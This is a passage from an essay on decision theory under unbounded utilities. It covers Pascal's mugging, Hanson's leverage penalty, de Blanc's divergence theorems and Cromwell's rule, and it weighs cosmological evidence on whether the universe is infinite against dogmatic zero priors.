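A low prior for the game as a whole does not make its expected value finite. Suppose the agent keeps the original probabilities for the payoffs but thinks there is only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that anyone will ever offer it the game. Each payoff then contributes 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the expected value instead of 1, and infinitely many contributions of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ still add up to infinity. To make the sum finite, the agent has to lower the probabilities of the large payoffs relative to the small ones, so that the probabilities fall faster as the payoffs grow.

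### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why probabilities might fall as stakes rise. Suppose a mugger says that your decision will settle the fate of N people. If that is true, the world contains at least N people, and hardly any of them can decide for all the rest. Before you consider any evidence about which person you are, the chance that you are the one who decides should be about 1 in N. This is the reasoning behind the leverage penalty.

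Hanson's argument has the advantage of resting on how rare a certain position is, not on a wish to make the arithmetic work, so someone with no interest in decision theory could accept it. But it applies most naturally to offers that involve other people. If a mugger threatens *you* with N years of pain, the threat doesn't require anyone else to exist, and it is less obvious why the probability should fall as N grows. Yudkowsky has suggested counting the parts of a causal network instead of people, which might cover such cases.

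The leverage penalty also concerns the agent's influence and puts little constraint on how large the world is. In the limit, it implies a zero chance of being the one person who decides the fate of infinitely many others, which gives the dogmatist an independent reason to assign zero probability to that possibility. But the agent choosing between saving ten people and saving one doesn't think it can affect infinitely many people. It thinks it might live in a universe that contains infinitely many, and the penalty gives it no reason to doubt that.

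### Why an exactly proportional penalty fails

The leverage penalty doesn't by itself make expected utilities converge, though people often propose it for that purpose. Suppose an agent might be able to save 10, 100, 1,000 or any higher power of ten people, and gives probability 9 × 10⁻ⁿ to being able to save 10ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1, but each possibility contributes 9 lives, so the expected number saved is 9 + 9 + 9 + …, which is infinite. If the possibilities with even n are instead threats to kill 10ⁿ people, the sum is 9 − 9 + 9 − 9 + …, which is undefined.

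Let the payoffs be 2ⁿ again, and let the probability of a payoff x be proportional to x⁻ˢ. The series converges exactly when s > 1, so it just fails to converge under the exact leverage penalty, where s = 1. The new probabilities in the table above have s = 2.

| s | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | infinite |
| 1.01 | about 146 |
| 1.1 | about 16 |
| 1.5 | about 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 |

Any penalty steeper than proportional is enough. But what the agent should do depends heavily on how much steeper it is, and Hanson's argument supports only s = 1. An agent choosing between a sure 10 and the gamble should take the 10 if s is 1.5 and the gamble if s is 1.1. It is hard to see what evidence could settle which value of s to use.

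Yudkowsky's solution combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty that Solomonoff induction puts on longer programs. The complexity penalty isn't enough on its own because, as *Pascal's Mugging* explains, it depends on a program's length and ignores its running time and memory use. It might be enough for an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, since describing the mugger's powers could easily take more than 332 binary digits, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and describing an offer to save a googolplex of lives takes far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ digits.

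Together, the two penalties make the expected total converge. If a hypothesis takes a program of L digits to state and puts N lives at stake, its probability is at most about 2⁻ᴸ/N, so it contributes at most about N × 2⁻ᴸ/N = 2⁻ᴸ lives to the total. The leverage penalty cancels the stakes, and with the usual way of encoding programs, the numbers 2⁻ᴸ add up to no more than 1 over all programs.

### Pascal's Muggle

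Such low priors can stop an agent from accepting even strong evidence. Yudkowsky, who came to favour the combined penalty, also wrote the best-known objection to it. In his example, a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the agent replies that the chance of its having so much influence is one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky, revealing a gap edged with blue fire, but the agent still refuses to believe that its five dollars will save anyone. Yudkowsky calls this agent "Pascal's Muggle", after the people in the Harry Potter books who have no magic.

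We can work through a milder case. Suppose the stranger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and the agent's prior that this is true is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent then sees something that is 10²⁰ times as probable if the stranger is telling the truth as it is if the stranger is lying. This is very strong evidence, roughly as strong as correctly calling 66 coin tosses in a row. Bayes' theorem says that we can multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

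10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁸⁰.

The agent has seen something miraculous, and it is still all but certain that the stranger is lying.

This agent could in principle change its mind. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰⁰ would bring it to even odds, and about 332 correctly called coin tosses would provide that much. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to us. If the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far are responsible for a future containing perhaps 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, he puts the prior probability of being one of them at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Ordinary experience of living on Earth could offset that prior, because it might well be 10⁶⁸ times as probable for one of those humans as for somebody picked at random from the whole history of the universe.

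A prior of one in a googolplex is much worse, because in practice it is as immovable as zero. Any experience that seems to support the stranger could also come from the agent's neurons rearranging themselves by chance. The probability of that is absurdly small but still far more than one in a googolplex, so no experience could ever convince the agent.

The problem also arises in science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. The agent has to reject them, because they would give people alive today too much influence. I think this objection is more serious than the one about the stranger. Most of us would happily disbelieve a stranger in an alley, but here the agent rejects good physics because of what it implies about the value of the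 agent's actions.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has replied that extremely low probabilities are not a problem in themselves. If someone is about to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, you must give some numbers a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, yet you immediately believe the person who tells you which number came up. This is a fair point, but I don't think it helps the Muggle much. If the number had been different, the person would almost certainly have announced a different one, so the announcement has an enormous likelihood ratio. The claim to control the fate of a googolplex of lives is much weaker evidence, because a fraud would say the same thing as someone who really did control them.

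The Muggle's behaviour can be more reasonable than its beliefs. In the case with 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the agent at first expects to save 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 1 life by paying. After seeing the miracle, it expects to save about 10⁻⁸⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰ lives, so it should hand over the five dollars, even though it still believes the stranger is almost certainly lying. More generally, with an exactly proportional penalty, the importance of the offer depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives.

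Yudkowsky found this state of mind unsatisfactory. If he saw a hole in the sky, he would conclude that his original prior was a mistake and start again with a better one. A perfect Bayesian never does this, but a person with limited reasoning ability may have good grounds to suspect that a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is wrong. However, an agent that may revise its prior whenever the evidence is striking no longer has the fixed rule that made the expected utilities converge.

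### Karnofsky's prior over the value of actions

Karnofsky's own approach starts from everyday scepticism about rough estimates. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky compares charities to beers. The website BeerAdvocate in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, so a beer with a single five-star review gets about 3.8 and one with a hundred gets about 4.9. Karnofsky argues that an estimate of how much good a donation will do should likewise move towards what we expected beforehand, and move further if the estimate is less reliable.

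In the formal model, the agent's prior over how valuable an action is follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and we can choose units so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Someone then estimates that the action is worth X, with a normally distributed error. The agent should average the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). For an estimate of 10, this gives the following results.

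| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of the action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets the standard deviation of the error equal to X. The adjusted value is then

X/(X² + 1),

which is slightly less than 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Bigger claims now count for less. With a leverage penalty the mugger gains nothing by raising the number, and here the mugger actually loses by it.

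Karnofsky says the same analysis works for a log-normal prior, which is a normal distribution over the logarithm of the value. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and someone claims a value of 10¹⁰ but could easily be wrong by ten orders of magnitude. The adjusted median is only about 1.3. Normal and log-normal distributions both have finite means, so an agent with either prior has a well-defined expectation.

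The researcher Carl Shulman objected that these priors rule out the problem by assumption. In a normal distribution, a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and one more than 100 above has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴. Yet a law of nature that allows enormous payoffs needn't be much more complicated than one that allows only small payoffs. If two hypotheses are about equally simple and fit the evidence equally well, we need a reason to think one of them is 10²¹⁵⁰ times less probable than the other.

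In Karnofsky's model, an estimate of 100 with an error of 1 has an adjusted value of 50, so the model seems to escape the Muggle's problem, but only because it assumes that errors are normally distributed too. Real estimates are sometimes worthless, and on this prior the chance that an honest estimate comes out near 100 is around 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶. An agent that allows even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the estimate is worthless will therefore conclude that it is, however careful the work behind it.

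Karnofsky replied that the GiveWell model doesn't commit anyone to a particular distribution. In a later exchange, Karnofsky added that the prior is about how good an action is compared with other actions, so it doesn't imply that any particular event is extremely improbable. Saving one child might also have a tiny chance of changing the far future, in which case even an action with astronomical stakes may not stand out. This is a good answer for comparing charities, but it doesn't restore expected utilities, because if every action has astronomical stakes, the agent still has to add them up. Karnofsky has more confidence in the intuition that we should discount shaky estimates than in the formal model.

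### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc's two theorems show how hard it is to choose a prior that falls fast enough without looking at the stakes. In his 2007 paper, the environment is a function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns another (the result). The agent has tried some actions and is considering a new one, k. Its prior gives every computable hypothesis that fits the data a probability above zero, with a computable lower bound that depends only on the number of the hypothesis's program in a list of all programs. In one example from the 2009 paper, program number i gets a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. The lower bound could also fall much faster, for example as 1/2^(2ⁱ).

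If the utility function is always at least as large in absolute value as some unbounded computable function, then the expected utility of k does not converge.

1. Let B(j) be the largest result that any of the first j programs gives for the input k, leaving out programs that never finish. B grows extraordinarily fast, and infinitely often it is larger than any given computable function. Otherwise there would be a computable function F that was always above B. A standard result in the theory of computation lets us write a program that uses its own number, m, and returns F(m). But B(m) must be at least as large as whatever program m returns, so B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts the assumption.
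2. For each j, take the program that produced B(j) and turn it into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces everything the agent has seen, and then responds to k with a result whose utility has a size of at least B(j). A computer can carry out this conversion automatically.
3. Since the floor is computable and so is the conversion, there is a computable function q such that the new hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j).
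4. B(j) is larger than q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of these, the utility multiplied by the probability has a size of at least 1. A series with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

The choice of floor doesn't affect the argument, because B eventually outpaces every computable rate of decline. More evidence doesn't help either, since the troublesome hypotheses are constructed to fit all the agent's data so far. New data can rule some of them out, but others always take their place.

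In the 2009 version, de Blanc shows that if utility is unbounded only above, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is unbounded only below, it is either −∞ or undefined.

Besides a bounded utility function and a smaller set of hypotheses, de Blanc lists two ways out. The agent's utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. De Blanc considers the assumption that it depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of about your family. But a similar theorem might hold for other utility functions. Or the utility function could be one that no computer could calculate. De Blanc's example isn't an appealing set of values. The agent values a sequence of perceptions by its complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces it. These utilities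 are unbounded, but a short program can't produce a very complex sequence, so with weights like 2⁻ⁱ the payoffs grow too slowly to cause trouble.

Yudkowsky's combined penalty avoids de Blanc's theorem in another way, because it has no computable floor. Setting the penalty for a hypothesis requires running its program to find out how much is at stake if the hypothesis is true. Some programs never finish, and no general method can determine which, so we can't calculate a floor from the program's number alone. De Blanc's theorem still allows a prior that makes expected utilities converge, but it shows that such a prior must depend on the stakes. An agent that sets its probabilities by simplicity and evidence, without considering what it values, won't end up with such a prior by chance.

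### Are our own probabilities steep enough?

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has suggested that most, and perhaps all, of the problems blamed on unbounded utilities come from utilities that are not *integrable* under the agent's probabilities. A utility function is integrable if the sum of probability × the absolute value of utility converges. On this view, unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are improbable enough.

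If an agent's utility function is integrable under two sets of probabilities, it is also integrable under any mixture of them. It also remains integrable when the agent updates on evidence. Suppose an agent has only positive payoffs and an expected utility of 3, and then learns something that had a probability of one in a million. Its new expected utility is at most 3 divided by one millionth, or 3 million, which is still finite. An agent that starts out with steep enough probabilities can therefore keep learning, and its expected utility will stay defined.

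The guarantee covers only finite mixtures. If we mix infinitely many sure payoffs of 2ⁿ with weights 2⁻ⁿ, we get the St Petersburg game, though each payoff is harmless on its own. Garrabrant's proposal therefore requires the agent to treat some combinations of acceptable prospects as unacceptable.

Garrabrant was commenting on an impossibility proof by the researcher Paul Christiano, which concerns preferences over all possible gambles. Christiano argues that the problem remains even if we consider only gambles that match our actual beliefs, because the expected number of happy people seems to diverge, like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg game. He also argues that a leverage penalty doesn't help. A universe that can contain one person who decides the fate of an enormous number of people can also contain an enormous number of people making ordinary, correlated decisions, so even the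 choice to have a sandwich would have enormous stakes.

Probabilities that fall quickly as the population grows can still give an infinite expected population. Suppose an agent thinks the probability that there are exactly N people is proportional to 1/N². The series 1/N² has a finite sum, so the probabilities can be scaled to add up to 1. But the expected number of people is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

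Wilkinson gives an argument that supports Christiano, although it concerns only finite values. The simple version is that someone might play the Pasadena game one day, so it would be overconfident to give this zero probability. Wilkinson doesn't find this version conclusive, because perhaps we *know* that nobody will ever play the game, in which case zero is the right probability. And even if every possible outcome deserves some probability, it doesn't follow that every possible probability distribution over outcomes does. Wilkinson even suggests that the dire consequences of considering every distribution might excuse us from doing so, which is close to what a dogmatist would say.

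The better version is a model of the distant future. Suppose life survives past the point where we can predict anything specific, and has spread into separate clusters around different galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries the clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can affect another. In any period, each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely. The total value is proportional to the clusters' combined years of survival, and it may be positive or negative, since the future may be happy or miserable.

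The resulting probabilities behave like those of a gamble that Wilkinson calls the Aquila game. For large values, the chance of getting more than v falls in proportion to 1/√v, so stakes a hundred times larger are only ten times less probable. The probability therefore falls even more slowly than an exact leverage penalty would require. The expected gains and losses are both infinite, so the total is undefined, even though the value of the future is certain to be finite.

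The model could be wrong for many reasons. For example, growth might have to stop eventually, or some exotic physical event could destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson answers that we don't know that either is true, and that any positive probability for the model is enough. Happy futures may well be more probable than miserable ones, but this only makes the distribution lopsided, and its expectation is still undefined.

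I find the argument persuasive against relying on low probabilities alone. If an agent gives the model one chance in a trillion, its probability for a future worth more than v must be at least a trillionth of the probability the model assigns. The agent's probability therefore can't fall as steeply with v as Garrabrant's proposal needs. So even an agent that is certain the universe is finite, and is willing to give large payoffs probabilities as low as it likes, must give this model a probability of exactly zero if it wants to keep adding up value without limit.

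## Zero probability and Cromwell's rule

If an agent gives a hypothesis a prior of exactly zero, no later evidence can raise that probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the standard warning against this *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong. The rule reserves probabilities 0 and 1 for what is logically impossible or logically certain. Lindley thought we should leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and we still wouldn't believe them.

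The formal version of Cromwell's rule is *regularity*. A credence function is regular if it gives a probability above zero to every proposition that is true in at least one possible world. An infinite universe is logically possible, since general relativity has consistent models in which space is infinite. Dogmatism therefore breaks both Cromwell's rule and regularity if it gives an infinite universe probability zero, but it breaks neither if it gives a prior of one in a trillion.

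### Why a zero prior never moves

Let H be a hypothesis with a prior of 0, and let E be any evidence with a probability above 0. "H and E" can't be more probable than H alone, so Cr(H and E) = 0. Then

Cr(H given E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E) = 0 / Cr(E) = 0.

The only exception is evidence that itself had probability 0, because then the formula gives 0/0. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, and H is the hypothesis that it always lands heads, which has probability 0. If you saw every toss except the first ten, and all of them were heads, you should presumably raise the probability of H to 1/1024. But this takes infinitely many observations, which no real agent will ever make.

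Unlike a prior of zero, a tiny positive prior can rise with evidence. Suppose an agent gives an infinite universe a prior of 10⁻³⁰ and then makes a series of independent observations, each ten times as probable if the universe is infinite as if it is finite. Each observation multiplies the odds by ten, so after thirty of them the odds are about even (10⁻³⁰ × 10³⁰ = 1).

| Observations | Credence, starting from 10⁻³⁰ | Credence, starting from 0 |
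|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 31 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.999 | 0 |

If each observation multiplies the odds by ten, an agent with a prior of 0.01 would reach even odds after about two observations. An agent with a prior of 10⁻³⁰ would need about 28 more, and no finite number of observations would raise a prior of zero.

### Arguments for regularity

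The best-known argument against giving a possibility zero probability is that we should remain able to learn that it is true. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's 1980 version of this argument. Lewis wrote that someone who starts with an irregular credence function and learns by conditionalization "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence for them.

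A related argument starts from our fallibility. The philosopher David Christensen points out that even if you have never made a mistake in balancing your chequebook, you can't be certain that you haven't made one this time. Likewise, someone who thinks they can prove that the universe must be finite can't be certain that their proof contains no mistake.

In 1955, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony used bets to argue for regularity. Ordinary coherence protects an agent from sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. They asked for *strict* coherence, which also rules out sets of bets that might lose money and can't make any. Suppose an agent is certain that the universe is finite. It should think $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the universe is finite and nothing if it is infinite. If it buys the ticket at that price, it can lose $1 but can't make a profit. An agent with a regular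 credence function would pay slightly less than $1, which would give it some chance of a profit.

The betting argument is weaker here than usual, because nobody knows how to settle a bet on whether the universe is infinite. Lewis's argument avoids this problem because it requires only that there could be evidence that ought to change the agent's mind.

### Possibilities that have to get zero

Throwing a dart at a board poses a problem for regularity. If the dart is equally likely to hit any point on the board, its probability of hitting any particular point is 0, yet it will hit one of them. Hájek and Jackson give the similar example of a radium atom that decays at exactly noon.

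The same problem arises for any uncountable set of mutually exclusive possibilities, not only for darts or atoms. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every possibility with a positive probability appears on one of these finite lists, so we could number them all 1, 2, 3, .... We can't number the points on a dartboard this way because there are uncountably many, so nearly all of them must have probability 0.

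Smaller sets of possibilities can also cause trouble. Greco describes a fair lottery in which the winner could be any natural number. If every number has the same positive probability k, the probabilities of some finite set of numbers add up to more than 1, however small k is. We could avoid this by giving the numbers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but then the lottery wouldn't be fair.

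Lewis and others reply that each number has an *infinitesimal* probability, one that is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Some number systems contain such quantities. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't save regularity. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a second forever, and let x be the probability that it always lands heads. The first toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads, so x is half the probability that every later toss lands heads. Now suppose someone starts tossing another fair coin one second after the first.

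1. The chance that the second coin always lands heads is also x, because it shouldn't matter when the tossing starts.
2. The second coin's tosses happen at the same moments as the first coin's tosses from the second onwards, and the coins are alike. The chance that those later tosses of the first coin are all heads is therefore x too.
3. So x = x/2, and the only solution is x = 0, even if we allow infinitesimals.

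Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, disputes the premise that the two infinite sequences have the same structure and so must have the same probability. A defender of regularity can say that the full run of heads requires one more head than the run from the second toss onwards, so it is half as probable. The drawback is that identical outcomes from two coins tossed at the same times can differ in probability because one coin was also tossed earlier.

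Hájek has described the wider dispute as something like an arms race. Defenders of regularity can always add more numbers for probabilities to take, but their critics can then propose a larger set of possibilities. Hájek and Jackson also note that someone can give God's existence a probability of 0 without being completely certain that there is no God, just as nobody is certain that the dart will miss a particular point. They add that such a credence might still be dogmatic, because the evidence might not justify it.

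A dogmatist could adopt an infinitesimal prior, which satisfies regularity and is smaller than any ordinary positive probability, but would lose the main advantage of regularity. Multiplying an infinitesimal by 10³⁰, or by any other finite number, gives another infinitesimal, so thirty observations that each multiplied the odds by ten would leave the agent almost exactly where it began. An infinitesimal also doesn't help with a world whose value is undefined, because any probability above zero makes the total undefined. If the value is infinite, the result depends on which infinitesimal the agent picks. Hájek and Jackson cite Sylvia Wenmackers's work on this in connection with Pascal's wager. If the infinitesimal is the reciprocal of the infinite utility, their product is 1, which a finite loss could outweigh. With a larger infinitesimal, the infinite term might again outweigh any finite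 loss.

Greco also objects to regularity, but for a reason that doesn't depend on infinity. A limited thinker can't keep track of every coherent hypothesis, and updating so many credences would take far too long. Greco suggests that we first build a small model of our situation and then use probabilities within it. Whether someone is open-minded then depends on how they choose what goes into the model. This might excuse a person who has never thought about the size of the universe, but it does much less to excuse a dogmatist, who has thought about it and plans to leave infinite worlds out whatever astronomers discover.

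### Is an infinite universe like a point on a dartboard?

The dartboard shows that some real possibilities have to get probability 0, but it doesn't justify giving 0 to any possibility we choose. Each point gets 0 because there are uncountably many points and we have no reason to favour any of them. The left half of the board still gets 1/2. "The universe is infinite" is more like the left half of the board, because it is one of two broad answers to a question and covers many detailed hypotheses about the shape and contents of space. The mathematics allows an agent to give it 0.01 or 0.5.

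A dogmatist might answer that an infinite universe has to be exactly flat, and that exact flatness is a single point in the continuous range of possible curvatures, positive and negative. If we spread our credence smoothly over that range, a curvature of exactly zero gets probability 0.

This argument has two problems. It rules out only flat universes, but a universe with negative curvature can also be infinite, and negative curvatures span a range of values, so the argument gives no reason to assign them zero probability. The same reasoning would also give zero probability to photons having exactly zero mass, since zero is only one point in a continuum of possible masses, yet physicists think that photons may be massless. In a debate about infinities on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant accepted this consequence and gave probability 0 to massless photons and to every other exact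 physical law. Most people would rather give some extra credence to simple values such as zero.

The probability that the universe is more than N light years across gets smaller as N grows, but it approaches the probability that the universe is infinite, which may not be zero. If an agent gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.3, then the probability of a universe wider than N never falls below 0.3. It is therefore circular to argue that an infinite universe has zero probability because these probabilities fall to zero, since they do so only if the agent already gives an infinite universe zero probability.

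### What astronomers can measure

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with a number written Ω_K. If Ω_K is negative, space is *closed*, like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, and its volume is finite. If Ω_K is zero, space is flat, and if it is positive, space is *open*. The simplest flat and open spaces are infinite.

The main evidence comes from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and from surveys of how galaxies cluster. *The open-Universe signal* (2026) collects the first four results below. The fifth is from *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses how gravity bends the background radiation. The last is from *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the microwave background and compares supernova distances with how fast the universe has expanded.

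| Data | Ω_K | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Planck satellite alone | about −0.044, give or take 0.02 | closed |
| Planck with gravitational lensing | −0.0106 ± 0.0065 | closed |
| Planck with earlier galaxy surveys | 0.0007 ± 0.0019 | flat |
| Microwave background with DESI, a newer galaxy survey | 0.0024 ± 0.0016 | open |
| Microwave background with newer lensing data | −0.0048 ± 0.0048 | flat or slightly closed |
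| Supernovae with DESI | 0.22 to 0.33, give or take 0.1 to 0.15 | open |

The recent hints of an open universe are weak. Turner and colleagues' main results are about two standard errors from flatness, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty. For one of their three supernova samples, the preference for an open universe disappears when they leave out the nearer supernovae. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) finds a gap of 2.5 standard errors when it combines the microwave background with DESI. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds a gap of about 2.4, but a different treatment of the microwave data brings this below 2. *The open-Universe signal* argues that the preference comes from the assumptions of the standard cosmological model. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reviews results from several other telescopes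 and surveys and finds them broadly compatible with flatness.

Even if the hints are right, the curvature is slight. *It's All Ok* (2025) calculates that the DESI result would give space a radius of curvature of about 21 Hubble lengths, or around 300 billion light years. That is more than six times the distance to the edge of the observable universe.

Better measurements could show that space is closed. If it also curves by the same amount everywhere, it would be finite, and the dogmatist would have been right. But no measurement could show that space is exactly flat, because every measurement has a margin of error, which would always include a very slightly closed universe. Many cosmologists expect that we will never be able to tell the two apart. The theory of inflation, on which the early universe expanded extremely fast, predicts a curvature far too small for present instruments to detect.

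Even perfect knowledge of the curvature wouldn't settle whether the universe is infinite because, as Askell noted, a flat or open universe can be finite. Ryan (2024), in *Cosmic topology, underdetermination, and spatial infinity*, gives the example of the hypertorus. It is like a three-dimensional version of a video game in which a spaceship that flies off the right edge of the screen reappears on the left. A hypertorus is flat everywhere, so an observer inside it would measure the same curvature as in infinite flat space. If our universe were a small enough hypertorus, light could travel all the way around it, and we would see matching circles in the microwave background in different parts of the sky. Astronomers have looked for these circles and haven't found them, but we wouldn't expect to find any if the hypertorus is much larger than the region we can see.

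This search can provide evidence on the question without settling it. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to an infinite universe, 1/4 to a finite one small enough to produce circles, and 1/4 to a finite one too large to do so. When astronomers find no circles, the agent rules out the small universe, and its credence in an infinite one rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The two remaining hypotheses predict the same observations, so its credence then stays at 2/3. An agent that began with zero credence in an infinite universe would instead become certain that the universe is finite and too large to produce circles.

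Ryan concludes that observations do not determine the overall shape of space, even if we assume that matter is spread evenly through the universe. This makes it unlikely that a discovery will embarrass the dogmatist, but it also means that astronomy gives the dogmatist no reason to assign zero probability in the first place.

### The case against physical infinities

The physicists Ellis, Meissner and Nicolai (2018) give reasons of another kind in *The physics of infinity*, which takes up the mathematician David Hilbert's claim that infinity cannot exist in physical reality. As Ryan reports their argument, physicists often use infinity harmlessly as a placeholder for something very large, but a theory that needs an actual infinity is a problem because actual infinities don't obey conservation laws. If a universe holds infinitely many particles and we add one more, the total doesn't change.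 An infinite quantity is also impossible to test, since nobody can finish measuring it.

George Ellis had made related arguments with William Stoeger and Ulrich Kirchner in *Multiverses and Cosmology*. They say that anything physical must have a determinate size, that infinity isn't a determinate size, and that no physical process can reach infinity by adding one thing after another.

*Cosmology and Science Education* (2012) describes Ellis as one of relatively few cosmologists to press these doubts. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Infinity Is a Beautiful Concept*, calls the existence of anything truly infinite an untested assumption behind all of modern physics. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* reports on a talk by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether the universe is infinite or "merely quite large". Carroll takes the second possibility seriously but thinks the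 burden of proof is on those who doubt infinity.

None of these arguments is conclusive. In the standard models, an infinite space is infinite from the beginning, so it doesn't have to grow to infinity. Ryan thinks that this needs explaining, which may be true, but that doesn't make it impossible. Conservation laws can still hold in every finite region of an infinite universe, and we have only ever checked them in finite regions. If we can't test whether the universe is infinite, we also can't test whether it is finite but far larger than the part we see.

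Like Hanson's argument for the leverage penalty, these arguments aren't motivated by a wish to make the arithmetic work, so an agent persuaded by them could justifiably lower its credence. Suppose it is 90% sure that physical infinities are impossible, and would otherwise give an infinite universe a probability of 0.5. Its credence should then be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it is 99.9999% sure, its credence should be 0.0000005. Its credence should reach zero only if it is certain that Ellis's argument is sound, and hardly anybody is certain of a philosophical argument about infinity.

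### An endless heaven and an endless frontier

In the Effective Altruism Forum debate over dogmatism, a critic described two experiences that ought to change a dogmatist's mind.

In the first, you wake up in what seems to be the heaven of the Bible, with many of the details right, and you live there for millennia. If your prior for an endless afterlife was zero, you must still be certain that this one will end.

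In the second, our descendants spread through space and find that today's evidence against an endless future was mistaken, perhaps because the universe was never expanding. They travel beyond what we can now observe, and then past the limits of any finite model that scientists had reason to propose. A dogmatist among them must still be certain that there is a limit, however far they go without meeting one.

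One reply was that anybody who had these experiences should suspect that they had gone mad. That suspicion is sensible at first, but it justifies a low credence in heaven, not a zero one. Suppose you think it 999 times as probable that you are hallucinating as that you are really in heaven. You then give heaven a probability of 0.001, and you can still ask how long it will last if it is real. The dogmatist's answer to that question seems unreasonable, regardless of how likely you are to be hallucinating.

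The reply is also weaker in the second case. Learning that cosmologists were wrong about the expansion of the universe would not feel much like a hallucination, since cosmologists have been wrong before. We could also imagine someone born a million years into the settlement of space who finds nothing strange about it.

In a more careful reply, a defender of dogmatism suggested that we might need to give zero probability only to the possibility that one of our decisions affects an infinite amount of value, and not to an infinite universe or even an infinite afterlife. A dogmatist who takes this view can accept whatever astronomers discover about the size of space. But the critic pointed out that if our descendants might create infinite value, then anything we do to prevent human extinction changes the probability that they will. The dogmatist would have to be certain that our descendants can't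 create infinite value, which brings back the problem with the endless frontier. Like the leverage penalty, this narrower use of zero probability also fails to address infinite worlds that the agent can barely affect.

### A huge finite world instead

The same defender asked whether thousands of years in heaven would really be evidence that it will last *forever*. Those years would fit a heaven that lasts 10¹⁰⁰ years just as well. This is the best defence of the zero prior. For any finite body of data, we can describe a finite world that is large enough to contain everything we have observed and that explains the data as well as an infinite one does. The dogmatist therefore seems to lose nothing by moving all the credence from infinite worlds to huge finite ones.

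An agent can give zero probability to infinite space with almost no risk that observation will prove it wrong. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, there is a limit to how far anyone on Earth will ever see. The agent can put its credence in a flat, finite universe many times larger than that limit, and it will then make the same predictions about every future observation as someone who believes space is infinite.

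Time is different, because we can keep waiting. Suppose two agents wake up in heaven. The first, a dogmatist, gives probability 1/t to heaven lasting more than t years, for any t of at least 1. The second gives probability 0.01 to heaven lasting forever, and otherwise agrees with the dogmatist.

| Years so far | Second agent's credence that heaven is endless | Second agent's chance that it lasts twice as long | Dogmatist's chance that it lasts twice as long |
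|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.955 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |

The dogmatist predicts well from day to day. After a thousand years, it thinks there is only about a 1 in 365,000 chance that heaven will end tomorrow. But it never learns to expect heaven's age to double again. If heaven is endless, every doubling happens, yet the dogmatist forever gives the next one a probability of 1/2, while the second agent soon learns to expect it.

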